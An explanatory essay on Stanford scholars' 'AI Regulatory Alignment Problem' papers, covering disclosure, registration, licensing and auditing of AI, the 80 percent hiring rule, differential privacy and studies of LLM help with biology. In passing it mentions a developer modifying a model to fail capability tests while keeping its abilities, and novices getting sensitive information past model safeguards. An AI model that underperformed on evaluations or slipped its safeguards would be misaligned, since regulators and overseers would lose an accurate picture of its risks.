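# "The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem": the argument of Guha, Lawrence, Gailmard, Ho and co-authors

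## The paper, its authors and the proposals it answered

In November 2023, eleven scholars, most of them at Stanford University, gave the name "regulatory alignment problem" to a weakness they saw in plans to regulate artificial intelligence. They argued that a rule on AI can miss the harm it targets, trade one public value for another without anyone admitting it, or require technology and government staff that do not exist. They therefore argued that before passing a rule, lawmakers should ask whether it would reduce the harm and whether anyone could comply with it.

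The name plays on the AI alignment problem, the concern that an AI system may not advance the goals and values of the people it should serve. That concern had become a reason to regulate AI, and the eleven authors applied it to the regulation itself. They made their case in two papers. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023; from here on, the Brief) is a seven-page paper for policymakers. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024; the Article) is an eighty-five-page article in the George Washington Law Review.

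### Washington in 2023

At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to regulate AI through safety standards, independent audits and a new agency that would license the development of advanced systems. Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, said at the hearing that he favored "an agency that issues a license and can take it away."

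Graham and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, then sponsored the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, which would have created an independent commission with the power to license the dominant technology platforms, including those that develop AI. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published an outline for a law on AI alone. Companies that build "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models," or models for high-risk uses, would have to register with an independent oversight body and take part in incident reporting. The outline also called for licenses, audits and public disclosures.

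By the fall, a leading company and senators of both parties were asking for much the same things, and academic researchers had been asking for some of them for longer. Guha and colleagues described the demand for regulation in the Brief as near "fever pitch." They granted that it might reflect legitimate concerns, but complained that few people had asked how any of these schemes would work in practice.

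### The four kinds of rule

The authors sorted the proposals into disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They chose these four because lawmakers and commentators proposed them most often. They left out other tools, such as a tax on computing power, but thought the same analysis would apply to those too. The table below follows the Article's definitions. A "deployer" is an organization that uses an AI system, as opposed to the developer that built it.

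| Proposal | What the rule requires | Example | Public gets the information? | Government reviews or approves? | Applies before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers or deployers share information about a system with the public | Executive Order 13,960 (2020), which told US federal agencies to publish lists of their AI uses | Yes | No | No |
| Registration | Developers or deployers give the government information about certain systems, sometimes with a ban on unregistered models | The EU AI Act, with its database of AI systems for areas such as law enforcement | No | Limited | Yes |
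| Licensing | Developers and others meet set criteria before they build or deploy certain systems | The Warren-Graham bill | Maybe | Yes | Yes |
| Auditing | Auditors verify that a system complies with regulations, best practices or standards | New York City's Local Law 144, on bias in automated hiring tools | No | Yes | No |

The Brief states more plainly that under licensing, an applicant must request and receive government approval before going ahead. It also allows for audits before or after a system goes into use, whereas the Article's table places auditing after release.

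Disclosure covers the widest range of duties, and Guha and colleagues divide it by what the public learns. An institution can reveal where it uses AI, as in the federal lists. A developer can reveal facts about one system, such as the make-up of its training data or its scores on public tests. A firm can also explain a single decision, as American credit law already requires lenders to do when they refuse a loan. Registration has two main forms, both of which Blumenthal and Hawley wanted. Some proposals cover only the most advanced models, on the theory that these carry the greatest risks, while others cover any model in a sensitive field.

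The authors call their classification approximate, and the categories do overlap. A firm that must calculate how well its model performs for different groups of people, and publish the result, has in effect audited itself. A disclosure rule can cost so much to follow that only a few companies can stay in the market, and it then works like a license or a ban. Half of the table's examples govern the users of AI, not companies like OpenAI: Executive Order 13,960 binds federal agencies, and New York's law makes employers responsible for the audit. Evidence about how those two rules worked is therefore only indirectly relevant to a plan to license the makers of the largest models.

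### The authors

Neel Guha and Christie Lawrence are the lead authors, and the Brief credits them with equal authorship. Guha was studying for both a law degree and a doctorate in computer science at Stanford, where Lawrence earned her law degree. Daniel Ho, the corresponding author, is a professor of law and political science with a courtesy appointment in computer science. He directs Stanford's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), which published the Brief with the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The other authors include the computer scientists Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani and Inioluwa Deborah Raji (of Berkeley) and the law professor Colleen Honigsberg. The mix of lawyers and computer scientists suits the argument, since the Article's abstract criticizes computer scientists who propose solutions that may be illegal and lawyers who propose rules that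 may be technically impossible.

Lindsey Gailmard, the paper's third author, was a postdoctoral scholar at RegLab when the work appeared. She still works there, as Research Manager according to Stanford RegLab's biography, *Lindsey Gailmard*, or Research Program Manager according to Stanford University's profile, *Lindsey Anne Gailmard*. She holds a doctorate in social science from the California Institute of Technology and studies how politicians manage the bureaucracy. In her dissertation, *Reputation and Accountability*, Gailmard (2024) examined how the threat of removal affects policymaking. Officials whom the president can remove at will want to look skilled, either as managers or as experts, which affects the policies they make. Her later articles cover presidential removals and how members of Congress intervene in veterans' appeals.

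This is closely related to one half of the Article's subject, whether government agencies can carry out what a law requires of them. The author note does not list which of the eleven authors wrote which parts, so those pages cannot be credited to her. Her later work has a firmer link, because in 2025 she published on the design of a reporting system for harms from AI, one of the remedies the Brief recommends.

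Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another of the eleven authors, had already co-written a proposal. A former justice of the California Supreme Court, he was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, published on July 12, 2023, four months before the Brief, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) called on governments to register every model near or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Developers would describe each model's size, training and known capabilities to the government in confidence. Anyone who deployed or used an unregistered model would break the law.

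The Article cites this piece as a leading example of registration but expresses doubt that thresholds of the kind it suggests would track risk. *AI Model Registries* (2024), a report that Cuéllar and O'Reilly helped to write, repeated the call for national registries two months before the Article came out. The two positions are closer than they look. Hadfield and colleagues wanted a registry because governments did not know who was building what, and they attached no other duties to it for the time being. The Brief starts from the same gap in governments' knowledge and accepts light registration as a supplement to incident reports.

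They also contrasted their registry with the draft EU law, which would have placed details of large models in a public database. Their registry would keep such details between the developer and the state. The Article's table hides this difference because it lists the EU law under registration and marks registration as giving the public no information. A footnote elsewhere in the Article mentions that proposals differ on this.

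### From working paper to law review

The oldest version is an undated working paper, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues' *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, whose title the Article kept. The authors called it an "Essay" for the George Washington Law Review's 2023 symposium on legally disruptive technologies, and thanked attendees for their comments. It mentions President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023. The Brief links to the working paper, and Stanford HAI's page for *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) dates the Brief to November 15, so some version of the working paper probably existed in the first half of November. The Article followed in December 2024.

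The journal's page for Guha and colleagues and the Article's first page both give volume 92, issue 6. Stanford Law School's entry gives issue 5, with the same page numbers, but the journal is the better authority on its own issues.

The Article also calls the Brief's regulatory mismatch and value conflict "vertical" and "horizontal" misalignment. Both labels predate 2024, since they already appear in the working paper, which has the same four proposals and tables as the Article and nearly the same wording over long stretches. The Article expands on the Brief with case detail, legal citations and an appendix that compares what a reader can learn about biological weapons from ChatGPT and Wikipedia. It adds much less to the working paper, which also refers to that appendix, although its table of contents does not list one.

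Most of the later edits are updates. In a footnote about whether open AI models or laboratories able to make pathogens would be more common "by 2024," the Article changes the year to 2025. It also cites the enacted EU AI Act instead of a press release, but still describes what the act "would require."

The Article corrects one of the working paper's examples of how agencies struggled with the federal lists of AI uses. The working paper says that Customs and Border Protection, the US border agency, refused to classify its face-scanning system as AI. The Article says only that the agency "initially" refused to do so publicly, and adds that the system appeared on the list after academic work drew attention to its absence. The footnote in both versions shows that the system was missing from the list, which is weaker than showing that the agency refused to classify it as AI. In the corrected example,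 the agency's disclosure was unreliable, but outsiders got it fixed.

The Brief and the Article also differ on a standard example from hiring. Many employers follow a federal rule of thumb under which a protected group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the majority's. The Brief warns that an algorithm built to meet this figure may resemble a quota, which American discrimination law disfavors. The Article instead warns that engineers will meet the figure by discarding the information that best predicts job performance. Both concerns could be valid, but lawmakers would need a different remedy for each.

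### The limits of the argument and the alarm of 2010

Guha and colleagues write mainly about the United States, though they think their framework would apply elsewhere. They deal with broad proposals for legislation and treat Biden's executive order only in passing. They mostly leave aside whether Congress could pass a given proposal, or whether a regulator could survive the politics of enforcing it. They rightly call this an important caveat. A rule that looks clumsy on paper may be the only version that could win enough votes, and its sponsors may already know its faults. A legislator can therefore use the analysis to see what is wrong with a bill and still not know whether to vote for it.

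The Article opens with the panic over synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms from manufactured DNA, but names the field only after describing the panic. In 2010 a technology executive, identified in a footnote as Craig Venter, told Congress that his company had made the first life form to come out of a computer. The press asked whether hobbyists could now engineer a plague at home, and a 2012 magazine article described an imagined virus tailored to the president's DNA. Some people wanted to restrict access to the science, while Anthony Fauci, then head of the federal institute for infectious diseases, warned against overregulation. The feared attacks did not come. A 2013 Wilson Center study found that most amateur biologists were still learning the basics, and that their habit of working in the open made it very unlikely that bad actors could hide among them.

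The AI debate of 2023 sounded much the same to the authors. That June, researchers at MIT reported that chatbots had, within an hour, suggested four potential pandemic pathogens to students with no scientific training, explained how to make them from synthetic DNA and named suppliers unlikely to check orders. The unpublished study got wide press coverage. The authors connect such reports with proposals to halt or restrict large language models (the systems behind chatbots), or to require registration or a license.

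Their reply concerns marginal risk, the danger a chatbot adds beyond what a person could already find. They report in their appendix that browsing Wikipedia turns up pointers much like those in the MIT study. A smaller model of another type, built for drug discovery, had produced 40,000 candidate toxic molecules in under six hours. The Article's first case of mismatch is therefore that a limit on large language models may leave the risk of an attack about the same if the information is available anyway.

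The comparison with 2010 supports the argument less than its prominent place suggests. We can learn little about the next alarm from one that faded, and Guha and colleagues say only that biohacking has proved benign "at least for the moment." Their test compared an encyclopedia with a 2023 chatbot, so it cannot settle what later, more capable models add. Even the chatbots in the MIT study gave advice on troubleshooting laboratory protocols, which is a different kind of help from a list of pathogens. The argument still supports a modest procedural point, that lawmakers should find out how much risk a model adds before choosing to regulate the model itself. Guha and colleagues accept that biosecurity risks might one day justify some limits on the spread of the most advanced models.

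## How regulation can be misaligned: the analogy and the two kinds of failure

Guha and colleagues introduce the AI alignment problem with a well-known parable. A chief executive sees that a shortage of paperclips is hurting productivity and orders an AI system that will make as many paperclips as possible. The system is so powerful that it kills people, including the executive, to get more material. The parable goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to *The Capitalist Alignment Problem*, an essay that applies the same analogy to companies, Bostrom in 2003 imagined a machine that turned first the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

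"The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem" divides the paperclip story into a value (productivity), an objective (maximizing paperclips) and a behavior (the killing). The objective can fail to capture the value, and the behavior can depart from what anyone wanted. Regulation works similarly. Lawmakers care about a value such as privacy, they write a rule that sets an objective, and companies change their behavior in response.

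Guha and colleagues call a break in this chain regulatory mismatch, or vertical misalignment, because the chain runs down a column of their table. Value conflict, or horizontal misalignment, occurs when a rule serves the value in its own column but damages a value in another. The table below condenses theirs.

| | Paperclips | Privacy | Fairness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Too few paperclips | Release of personal data | Disparities in hiring | Spread of information about making bioweapons |
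| Value | Productivity | Privacy | Fairness | Safety |
| Objective | Maximize paperclips | Differential privacy | The 80 percent rule | Limits on large language models |
| Behavior | The system kills people for material | Firms choose settings that leave personal data unprotected | Firms discard the best predictor of job performance | People turn to smaller or proprietary models, and authorities see less of the risk |

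Guha and co-authors credit the idea of mismatch to Stephen Breyer, who later joined the Supreme Court. In his 1982 book *Regulation and Its Reform*, Breyer wrote that regulation sometimes goes wrong through "a failure to correctly match the tool to the problem at hand."

In the simplest case, a regulatory tool fails to reduce the harm it targets, or makes it worse. The Article lists ten kinds of harm that people hope to prevent by regulating AI, from buggy code to a global pandemic, and these call for different tools. Someone who fears that AI could destroy humanity might restrict access to computing power, while someone who fears that a few companies will dominate the industry might subsidize that access. A bill that restricts computing power to promote competition would therefore undermine its own goal. The authors also doubt that a tax on energy-intensive computing is the right remedy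 for AI's carbon emissions, because a lawmaker who cares about the climate has no clear reason to tax AI and leave other polluters alone.

### The 80 percent rule in numbers

The 80 percent rule for hiring is a subtler example because it does address the harm. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, compares the rates at which employers select applicants from different groups. If a group's rate is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate, the EEOC treats this as initial evidence of disparate impact. A practice has a disparate impact if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether or not the employer intends it.

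Suppose a firm's hiring software selects 50 of 100 majority applicants and 35 of 100 minority applicants. The ratio of the minority selection rate to the majority rate is 35 to 50, or 0.70, and the firm fails. If the software selected 40 minority applicants, the ratio would be 0.80 and the firm would pass.

One way to reach 40 is to remove information. Suppose the software relies heavily on a skills test on which majority applicants score higher on average. The firm deletes the test scores and retrains the software, which now selects 50 majority applicants and 40 minority applicants. But the test scores were the software's best predictor of who could do the job. If 70 of the 85 people selected before would have been good workers, and only 65 of the 90 selected now would be, the firm has made more hires but has fewer good workers. Some capable applicants, possibly including minority applicants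 who did well on the test, have lost their places to less capable ones. The ratio doesn't reflect any of this because it depends only on how many people from each group are selected. According to the Article, software developers commonly meet the rule this way, by discarding information that correlates strongly with group membership.

The firm could also keep the test and have the software add the next five minority applicants on the list. This preserves more accuracy, but the firm would be choosing people by group to reach a target number. That resembles a quota, a problem Guha and colleagues warn of in the Brief.

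The firm has a third option, which neither complaint addresses. It could look for a test that predicts performance equally well with a smaller gap between the groups. Dropping a feature can also be the right decision if the feature reflects where people grew up more than how well they work. Whether the rule fails therefore depends on which feature the firm drops. The authors cite a technical paper for the practice of dropping features, but they name no employer whose hiring got worse, so the example shows how the rule can fail but not how often it does.

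The stronger objection to using the rule as a measure of fairness is that even a perfect tool could fail it. If 60 of the majority applicants and 40 of the minority applicants can do the job, and the software identifies every one of them correctly, the selection ratio is 0.67. To pass, the firm would have to select eight minority applicants who cannot do the job or reject ten majority applicants who can. American law is more flexible than the rule. An employer can defend a practice by showing that it serves a legitimate purpose, and the person suing must then show that a less discriminatory alternative would have served that purpose as well. The 80 percent figure is guidance about when to look more closely, and problems arise when a firm treats it as the whole law.

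The authors call the rule a "quasi-regulatory objective" because many companies chose the figure as their test of whether an algorithm is biased, though the EEOC had offered it only as guidance. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies' techniques for limiting bias and protecting privacy also help them influence the law. (Yew was a research assistant on the Article.) On this view, a mismatch need not be a lawmaker's mistake, because the regulated companies may have helped decide what counts as compliance.

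### Privacy against the measurement of bias

Differential privacy, the paper's other technical example, is a method for publishing statistics about a group of people while hiding whether any one person is in the data. The publisher adds random noise, and two parameters, epsilon (ε) and delta, set the strength of the protection. If delta is zero, adding or removing one person can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. That factor is about 1.1 when epsilon is 0.1, so an outsider learns almost nothing about the person, but it is about 22,000 when epsilon is 10, which makes the guarantee practically worthless. A law that required differential privacy without setting the parameters, which Guha and colleagues call "mathematical window dressing," would let a firm comply at either value.

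Lawmakers could close that gap by fixing a low epsilon, but the added noise would then distort statistics, especially those on small minorities. An error of ten people hardly matters in a count of 10,000 but ruins a count of 20. The authors' table gives this as the example of value conflict, because the noise that protects privacy also hides racial disparities. The same rule can therefore fail through mismatch if epsilon is high and through value conflict if it is low.

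Their main example of value conflict is the "privacy-bias trade-off." An agency that wants to know whether its program treats racial groups differently has to know the race of the people it serves. But data minimization, the principle that an organization should collect only the personal data it needs, discourages the agency from asking about race. US federal agencies have worked under a version of this principle since the Privacy Act of 1974. When President Biden ordered them in 2021 to assess the racial equity of their programs, 21 of 25 agencies reported data problems that impeded the work.

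That count comes from a 2023 study that Daniel Ho, the Article's corresponding author, wrote with four colleagues. It is good evidence that agencies lacked data, but it does not by itself show how many of the 21 lacked it because of the Privacy Act. The conflict also depends on what lawmakers mean by privacy. If they mean that the government should not hold the data at all, it cannot test for bias directly. If they mean that few officials should be able to see the data, an agency could collect it, restrict access and let a small team run the tests. Part of the conflict therefore comes from the rule lawmakers chose to protect privacy, and a better rule would reduce that conflict.

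Guha and co-authors see the same kind of tension between "international competitiveness" and "trustworthy AI," because bills to speed up AI development can undercut safeguards that slow it down. They also point out that limits on open models, which anyone can download, might reduce a speculative risk of catastrophe while making it harder for outsiders to test the models for bias. They criticize sponsors of AI bills for promising transparent, private, fair, explainable and accurate systems as if these goals never conflicted, though they do not claim that such conflicts have a correct answer.

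### Bioweapons as a test of the argument

The bioweapons example of mismatch has the highest stakes, and researchers have since produced evidence that bears directly on it. Guha and co-authors base their case on an MIT study of chatbots and pandemic pathogens, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023). Soice and colleagues described the study as a classroom exercise, not a rigorous experiment. It involved only three groups of three or four people, and every group used chatbots, so it could not show what the chatbots added. Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a non-expert through causing a pandemic, but feared that they soon would.

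Guha and colleagues compared Wikipedia with chatbot answers taken from the MIT paper, rather than questioning a chatbot themselves. The match is close on the choice of pathogen, because Wikipedia lists the same ones. On planning and acquisition, the Wikipedia passages are general remarks about biosecurity policy, and one describes an attack of this kind as "possible but unlikely." The appendix omits the chatbots' help with troubleshooting. It shows that the topics were public, but not that a Wikipedia reader would get as much help.

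*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) already showed the gap between those two claims. It left open whether the chatbots of the time taught such subjects better than a search engine, but listed reasons why later ones might. A language model can combine many sources, adapt an explanation to a beginner and raise points the user did not know to ask about.

The authors concluded from their comparison that if open models are going to multiply faster than laboratories and suppliers, controls on the laboratories and suppliers may work better. Making bioweapons is already illegal, and anyone who tries needs a laboratory and materials as well as information. The authors suggested that the government investigate laboratories outside the industry's screening system and audit contractors that handle pathogens. Soice and colleagues had wanted something similar, the screening of all synthetic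 DNA, but they also wanted outside testing of models before release and the removal of dangerous papers from training data.

#### What later studies found

Two studies published in February 2026 compared people using language models with people using only the internet, a comparison the appendix could not make. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a desk, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. They also outscored experts working without AI on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. Only 57 people took part, and they knew which group they were in, but it is hard to attribute such a large effect to these limitations. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting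 sensitive information out of the models despite the safeguards.

The advantage shrank in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without language models for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks together represented the production of a virus, and the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent), a difference that was not statistically significant.

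With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. People with models got further through most of the procedures, and when the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from a modest reduction to a 2.6-fold increase. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. One of the trial's authors, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), recalled that they ran it because a model had outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, and nobody knew whether that would help a beginner in the lab.

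Both studies used models from 2025, and developers have since become more worried. OpenAI executives had expected this, telling reporters in June 2025 that coming models would probably reach the company's high-risk level for biology (Fortune, 2025). In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on pre-release tests, Anthropic judged that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors." For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. MCNAIR reviewed the published evidence for the finding on novel weapons and objected that the tests with people may have involved fewer than ten experts.

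This evidence weakens the claim that many models may do little more than "regurgitate" what a library already holds. That was a reasonable doubt in 2023, but Zhang and colleagues have since shown that people with only internet access do far worse on written tasks than people who also have a model, and a leading developer says its own model would give real help with a known weapon. The argument about substitutes is also weaker. Limiting the strongest models achieves little if a smaller model is just as useful, but it may delay an attacker if the strongest models are noticeably more helpful.

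The question about marginal risk still matters, and there is still a case for regulating laboratories and suppliers. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, most people failed at the laboratory work whatever on-screen help they had. More skill also need not mean proportionally more danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future trial found that models made novices five times as successful, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double, which is still a large increase for a risk of this kind. Guha and co-authors inferred that laboratories are the better target, which made sense when models seemed to add little. If models supply some of the skill, and laboratories and suppliers provide the means, a government has reason to control both, roughly as Soice and colleagues proposed.

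### How far the analogy holds

Guha and colleagues build on the AI alignment problem but avoid discussing it in detail "for simplicity," as they explain in a footnote. In another footnote, they introduce two terms from technical research. Outer alignment concerns whether the objective matches the value, and inner alignment concerns whether the system's behavior matches the objective. The parable illustrates only a failure of outer alignment, because the executive asks for the wrong thing and the machine does exactly as asked. Inner alignment would fail if developers trained a system to make paperclips and it came to pursue something else.

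The paper's regulatory examples have the same limitation. A firm that deletes its best predictor and reaches 40 has followed the rule of thumb, and a firm that sets epsilon to 10 has complied with a law that never mentions epsilon. The closest regulatory equivalent to inner misalignment would be a firm that reports selecting 40 but actually selects 35. Such evasion matters a great deal in practice, but "The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem" treats it mostly outside the analogy, as a question of whether agencies can enforce the rules.

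Value conflict fits the parable even less well, since the executive has only one value in view. A legislature has hundreds of members, who may vote for the same clause for opposite reasons, so there may be no single goal to check the result against. Trade-offs between public aims are also much older than AI, and Guha and co-authors did not need the parable to find them. Research on AI alignment offers a better parallel, which they pass over. Korinek and Balwit, in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish whether a system serves its operator's goals from whether it serves society. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats alignment itself as a matter of governance, and asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve it. LaCroix borrows from the economics of principals and agents, which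 studies how one party gets another with different interests to act on its behalf. That describes a regulator and a company better than the paperclip machine does, because a company, unlike the machine, already has interests before anyone gives it an objective. It has a business to protect and can lobby to change the rule. A regulator can also amend a rule that goes wrong, an option the executive never gets.

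The analogy is still useful because the parable shows that an imperfect target can become more harmful the harder someone works to hit it. Breyer's older language of mismatch does not bring this out, since it suggests a tool that does not fit, and a lawmaker might assume that such a tool will only have a weak effect. A manager who keeps the 80 percent rule in mind while reading applications will probably do little damage with it. When a firm writes the same figure into software that searches thousands of possible models for one that passes, the software will find whatever route is easiest, including deleting the best evidence about who can do the job. In that case regulatory misalignment is no longer only a metaphor, because the flawed rule has become part of an AI system's objective.

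## Whether the four proposals can be carried out

A law that targets the right harm can still fail if companies cannot comply with it or officials cannot enforce it. Guha and colleagues check each of the four proposals for both problems. A proposal is technically feasible if engineers agree on working methods for doing what it requires. It is institutionally feasible if the executive branch has the capacity to write the detailed rules and enforce them.

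A method can exist and still be of little use to a lawmaker. If a law required every AI system to explain its predictions, developers might have to pick a less accurate model because it is easier to explain. Engineers also have trouble producing explanations for the most advanced systems and disagree about what a good explanation is. Guha and colleagues raise a similar doubt in the Brief about the Blumenthal-Hawley outline, which mentions watermarks (hidden signals that mark content as AI-made). Experts disputed whether anyone could reliably watermark text.

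The authors take their emphasis on compliance from Cynthia Giles, a former head of enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, who wanted regulators to write environmental rules "with compliance built in." If companies follow a rule only when an inspector visits, and the agency has few inspectors, companies will often break the rule. A lawmaker who knows this might prefer a modest requirement that companies will meet to a strict one that they will ignore.

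### Disclosure and the government's own lists

Of the four proposals, disclosure requires the least work from government, because an agency can leave companies to collect and publish the information. It also requires less agreement, since lawmakers who are divided over whether the police should use facial recognition may still agree that the public should know when the police use it.

Disclosure is technically difficult because a company may not have the information. Federal guidelines ask developers to outline a project's potential risks, but developers may be unable to forecast what a new system will do once people use it. The institutional difficulty is checking what companies publish. Guha and colleagues point to nutrition labels, a popular model for AI disclosure. Federal food agencies had stopped sampling products at random, and in 1994 Congress's auditors warned that the accuracy of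 some 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry.

Disclosure has proved difficult inside the government. About thirty Stanford students needed more than a year to catalogue federal uses of AI. When Executive Order 13,960 later required agencies to list their own uses, at best half of those with known uses published anything. Agencies worked from different definitions of AI, and small agencies struggled most.

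The combined federal inventory has since grown to more than 1,700 entries for 2024, over twice as many as the year before, and the Trump administration's April 2025 guidance still requires agencies to report every year. Inexperience and vague instructions probably explain part of the early failure, and a government can fix both. But the longer lists may still be incomplete, because agencies decide what to count.

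New York has also had trouble keeping track of the AI its agencies use. The state comptroller's review of four state agencies, including the prison and motor vehicle departments, covered 2019 to late 2024, according to Government Technology. The comptroller said there was "no inventory of what AI the state is using," in an announcement reposted by New York Public Personnel Law (2025). One agency did not count its facial recognition as AI, much as Customs and Border Protection had left its face scanner off the federal list. New York City still lacks a complete inventory and relies on its agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

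Guha and colleagues conclude from research on other disclosure laws that disclosure works best when people can understand the information, act on it and verify it. Even accurate information can be useless for a particular decision. A fuel-economy figure helps a family choose between two minivans, but it is unlikely to settle a choice between a minivan and a two-seater convertible. For the same reason, they would rather have developers publish how well a system performs than what data went into it. A doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnostic tool, for example, needs to know how often it is wrong. Meta's Galactica model made up scientific claims even though it was trained on carefully selected scientific papers, which would have looked reassuring on a label.

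They fear that disclosure could have the side effect of falsely reassuring the public. A published list gives the impression that the public knows what the government is doing, and people lose trust when someone finds a heavily used system missing from it. Disclosure can also make decisions worse. In several experiments, advisers who had disclosed a conflict of interest then gave more biased advice, and the people they advised felt less comfortable rejecting it.

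### Registration and the compute thresholds

A registration law has to specify which models developers must register. Lawmakers worried about catastrophe would like to register the models that could cause one, but researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a model could. Several proposals therefore use a stand-in, such as the model's size or the amount of training computation.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. (The Article defines its unit as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed, not the size of a run.) A common approximation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24, operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose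 model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Doubling the training data would move this model from below that threshold to above it, but the calculation doesn't measure what the model can do.

Guha and colleagues object that better algorithms let small models catch up with large ones, so a fixed threshold soon misses models that matter. Developers can also make a model more capable after its release by training it further or connecting it to other software. One of the paper's examples is Alpaca, a small model from a Stanford team that included co-author Percy Liang. The example is weaker than it looks, because the team trained Alpaca on answers from a much larger OpenAI model. It shows that imitating a large model is cheap, but someone had to build the large model first.

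Thresholds also encourage evasion. Guha and colleagues suggest in the Brief that a developer could train several models just below the limit and combine their outputs. Similarly, when the United States banned exports of Nvidia's most powerful chips to China, the company designed slower chips that fell under the limit. If a threshold were based on test scores, a developer could modify a model to fail the test while keeping its abilities.

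Lawmakers adopted compute thresholds anyway. California's 2025 law on frontier models and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. The drafters anticipated some of the objections. In Europe, a developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it. California includes the computation a developer uses for later modifications in the total.

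A poor proxy also does less damage in these laws than it would in a ban, because a developer whose harmless model crosses the threshold has to do some extra paperwork and testing but can still release it. Missing a dangerous model that stays below the threshold is more serious, and the two state laws have no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate such a model.

Both states reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's version takes effect in January 2027, according to GLACIS (2026). The revenue threshold spares small companies, but it has the same fault that Guha and colleagues found in the Warren-Graham bill, which covered only companies with many users and high sales. They pointed out that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT. A company with almost no revenue can also carry out an enormous training run if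 investors pay for it.

The institutional obstacles to registration are volume and enforcement. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, already hosted more than 120,000 of them, and a broad rule could overwhelm a regulator with filings. A high compute threshold largely solves that problem, since few of those models come close to it, but it doesn't make registration easier to enforce. For example, US law requires the sponsors of clinical trials to record their results in a federal database, with penalties of thousands of dollars a day for delay. Almost 55 percent of the trials in one sample broke the reporting rules, and officials avoided punishing anyone.

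The authors also worry that registration could leave the government knowing less. Much of what the public knows about large models comes from academic researchers and people who work on open models. If registration burdens them, it will slow the research regulators need.

### Licensing

Markus Anderljung and colleagues from AI companies, universities and research institutes made the fullest case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that a model can develop dangerous abilities its developers did not expect, that it is hard to stop people from misusing a released model, and that its abilities tend to spread to others. Penalties imposed after harm occurs may therefore come too late. They suggested that developers of models that pose severe risks to public safety might need a license before wide release, much as drug companies need approval before selling a new medicine.

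They also considered requiring a license to develop such models, because a thief could steal a model before its release and a company might use a dangerous model internally without releasing it. A developer could get the license by showing that it had protected its systems against theft and assessed the risks before training.

Guha and colleagues argue that a regulator licensing AI models would not know what to test. Safety officials can design crash tests to resemble common accidents because they know how people use cars. A foundation model has no single use, and its developers may not know most of its uses when they finish it. Developers also update their models often, so a regulator would have to decide when a change is large enough to require a new license. Requiring one too often would delay fixes for known faults.

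This objection is strong against a license that certifies a model as safe in general, but weaker against what Anderljung and colleagues had in mind. A regulator can test whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon without listing everything else people might do with it. The regulator would still need to decide how much help is too much, and the lack of agreed standards makes that difficult.

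The nearest American precedent is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had authorized 950 medical devices with AI by August 2024, the first in 1995. The agency has also partly solved the problem of updates by letting a manufacturer describe planned changes in its application and later make them without a new review. The plan does not cover a move to a different group of patients.

The 950 devices are a weaker precedent than they appear. Most reached the market by being shown to be substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, and a new frontier model may have no such predecessor. A foundation model also lacks a known purpose, unlike a device that reads one kind of scan.

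A licensing agency would need enough experts to judge applications and a way to deal with developers abroad. But Guha and colleagues' main objection is that licensing protects the companies already ahead. Bringing a new drug to market costs a median of $1.1 billion by one estimate, and few companies can pay that. Established AI companies could afford a similar process and might welcome it. In the Brief, Guha and colleagues note that several had endorsed forms of licensing, and suggest that the motive may be "the risk of growing competition."

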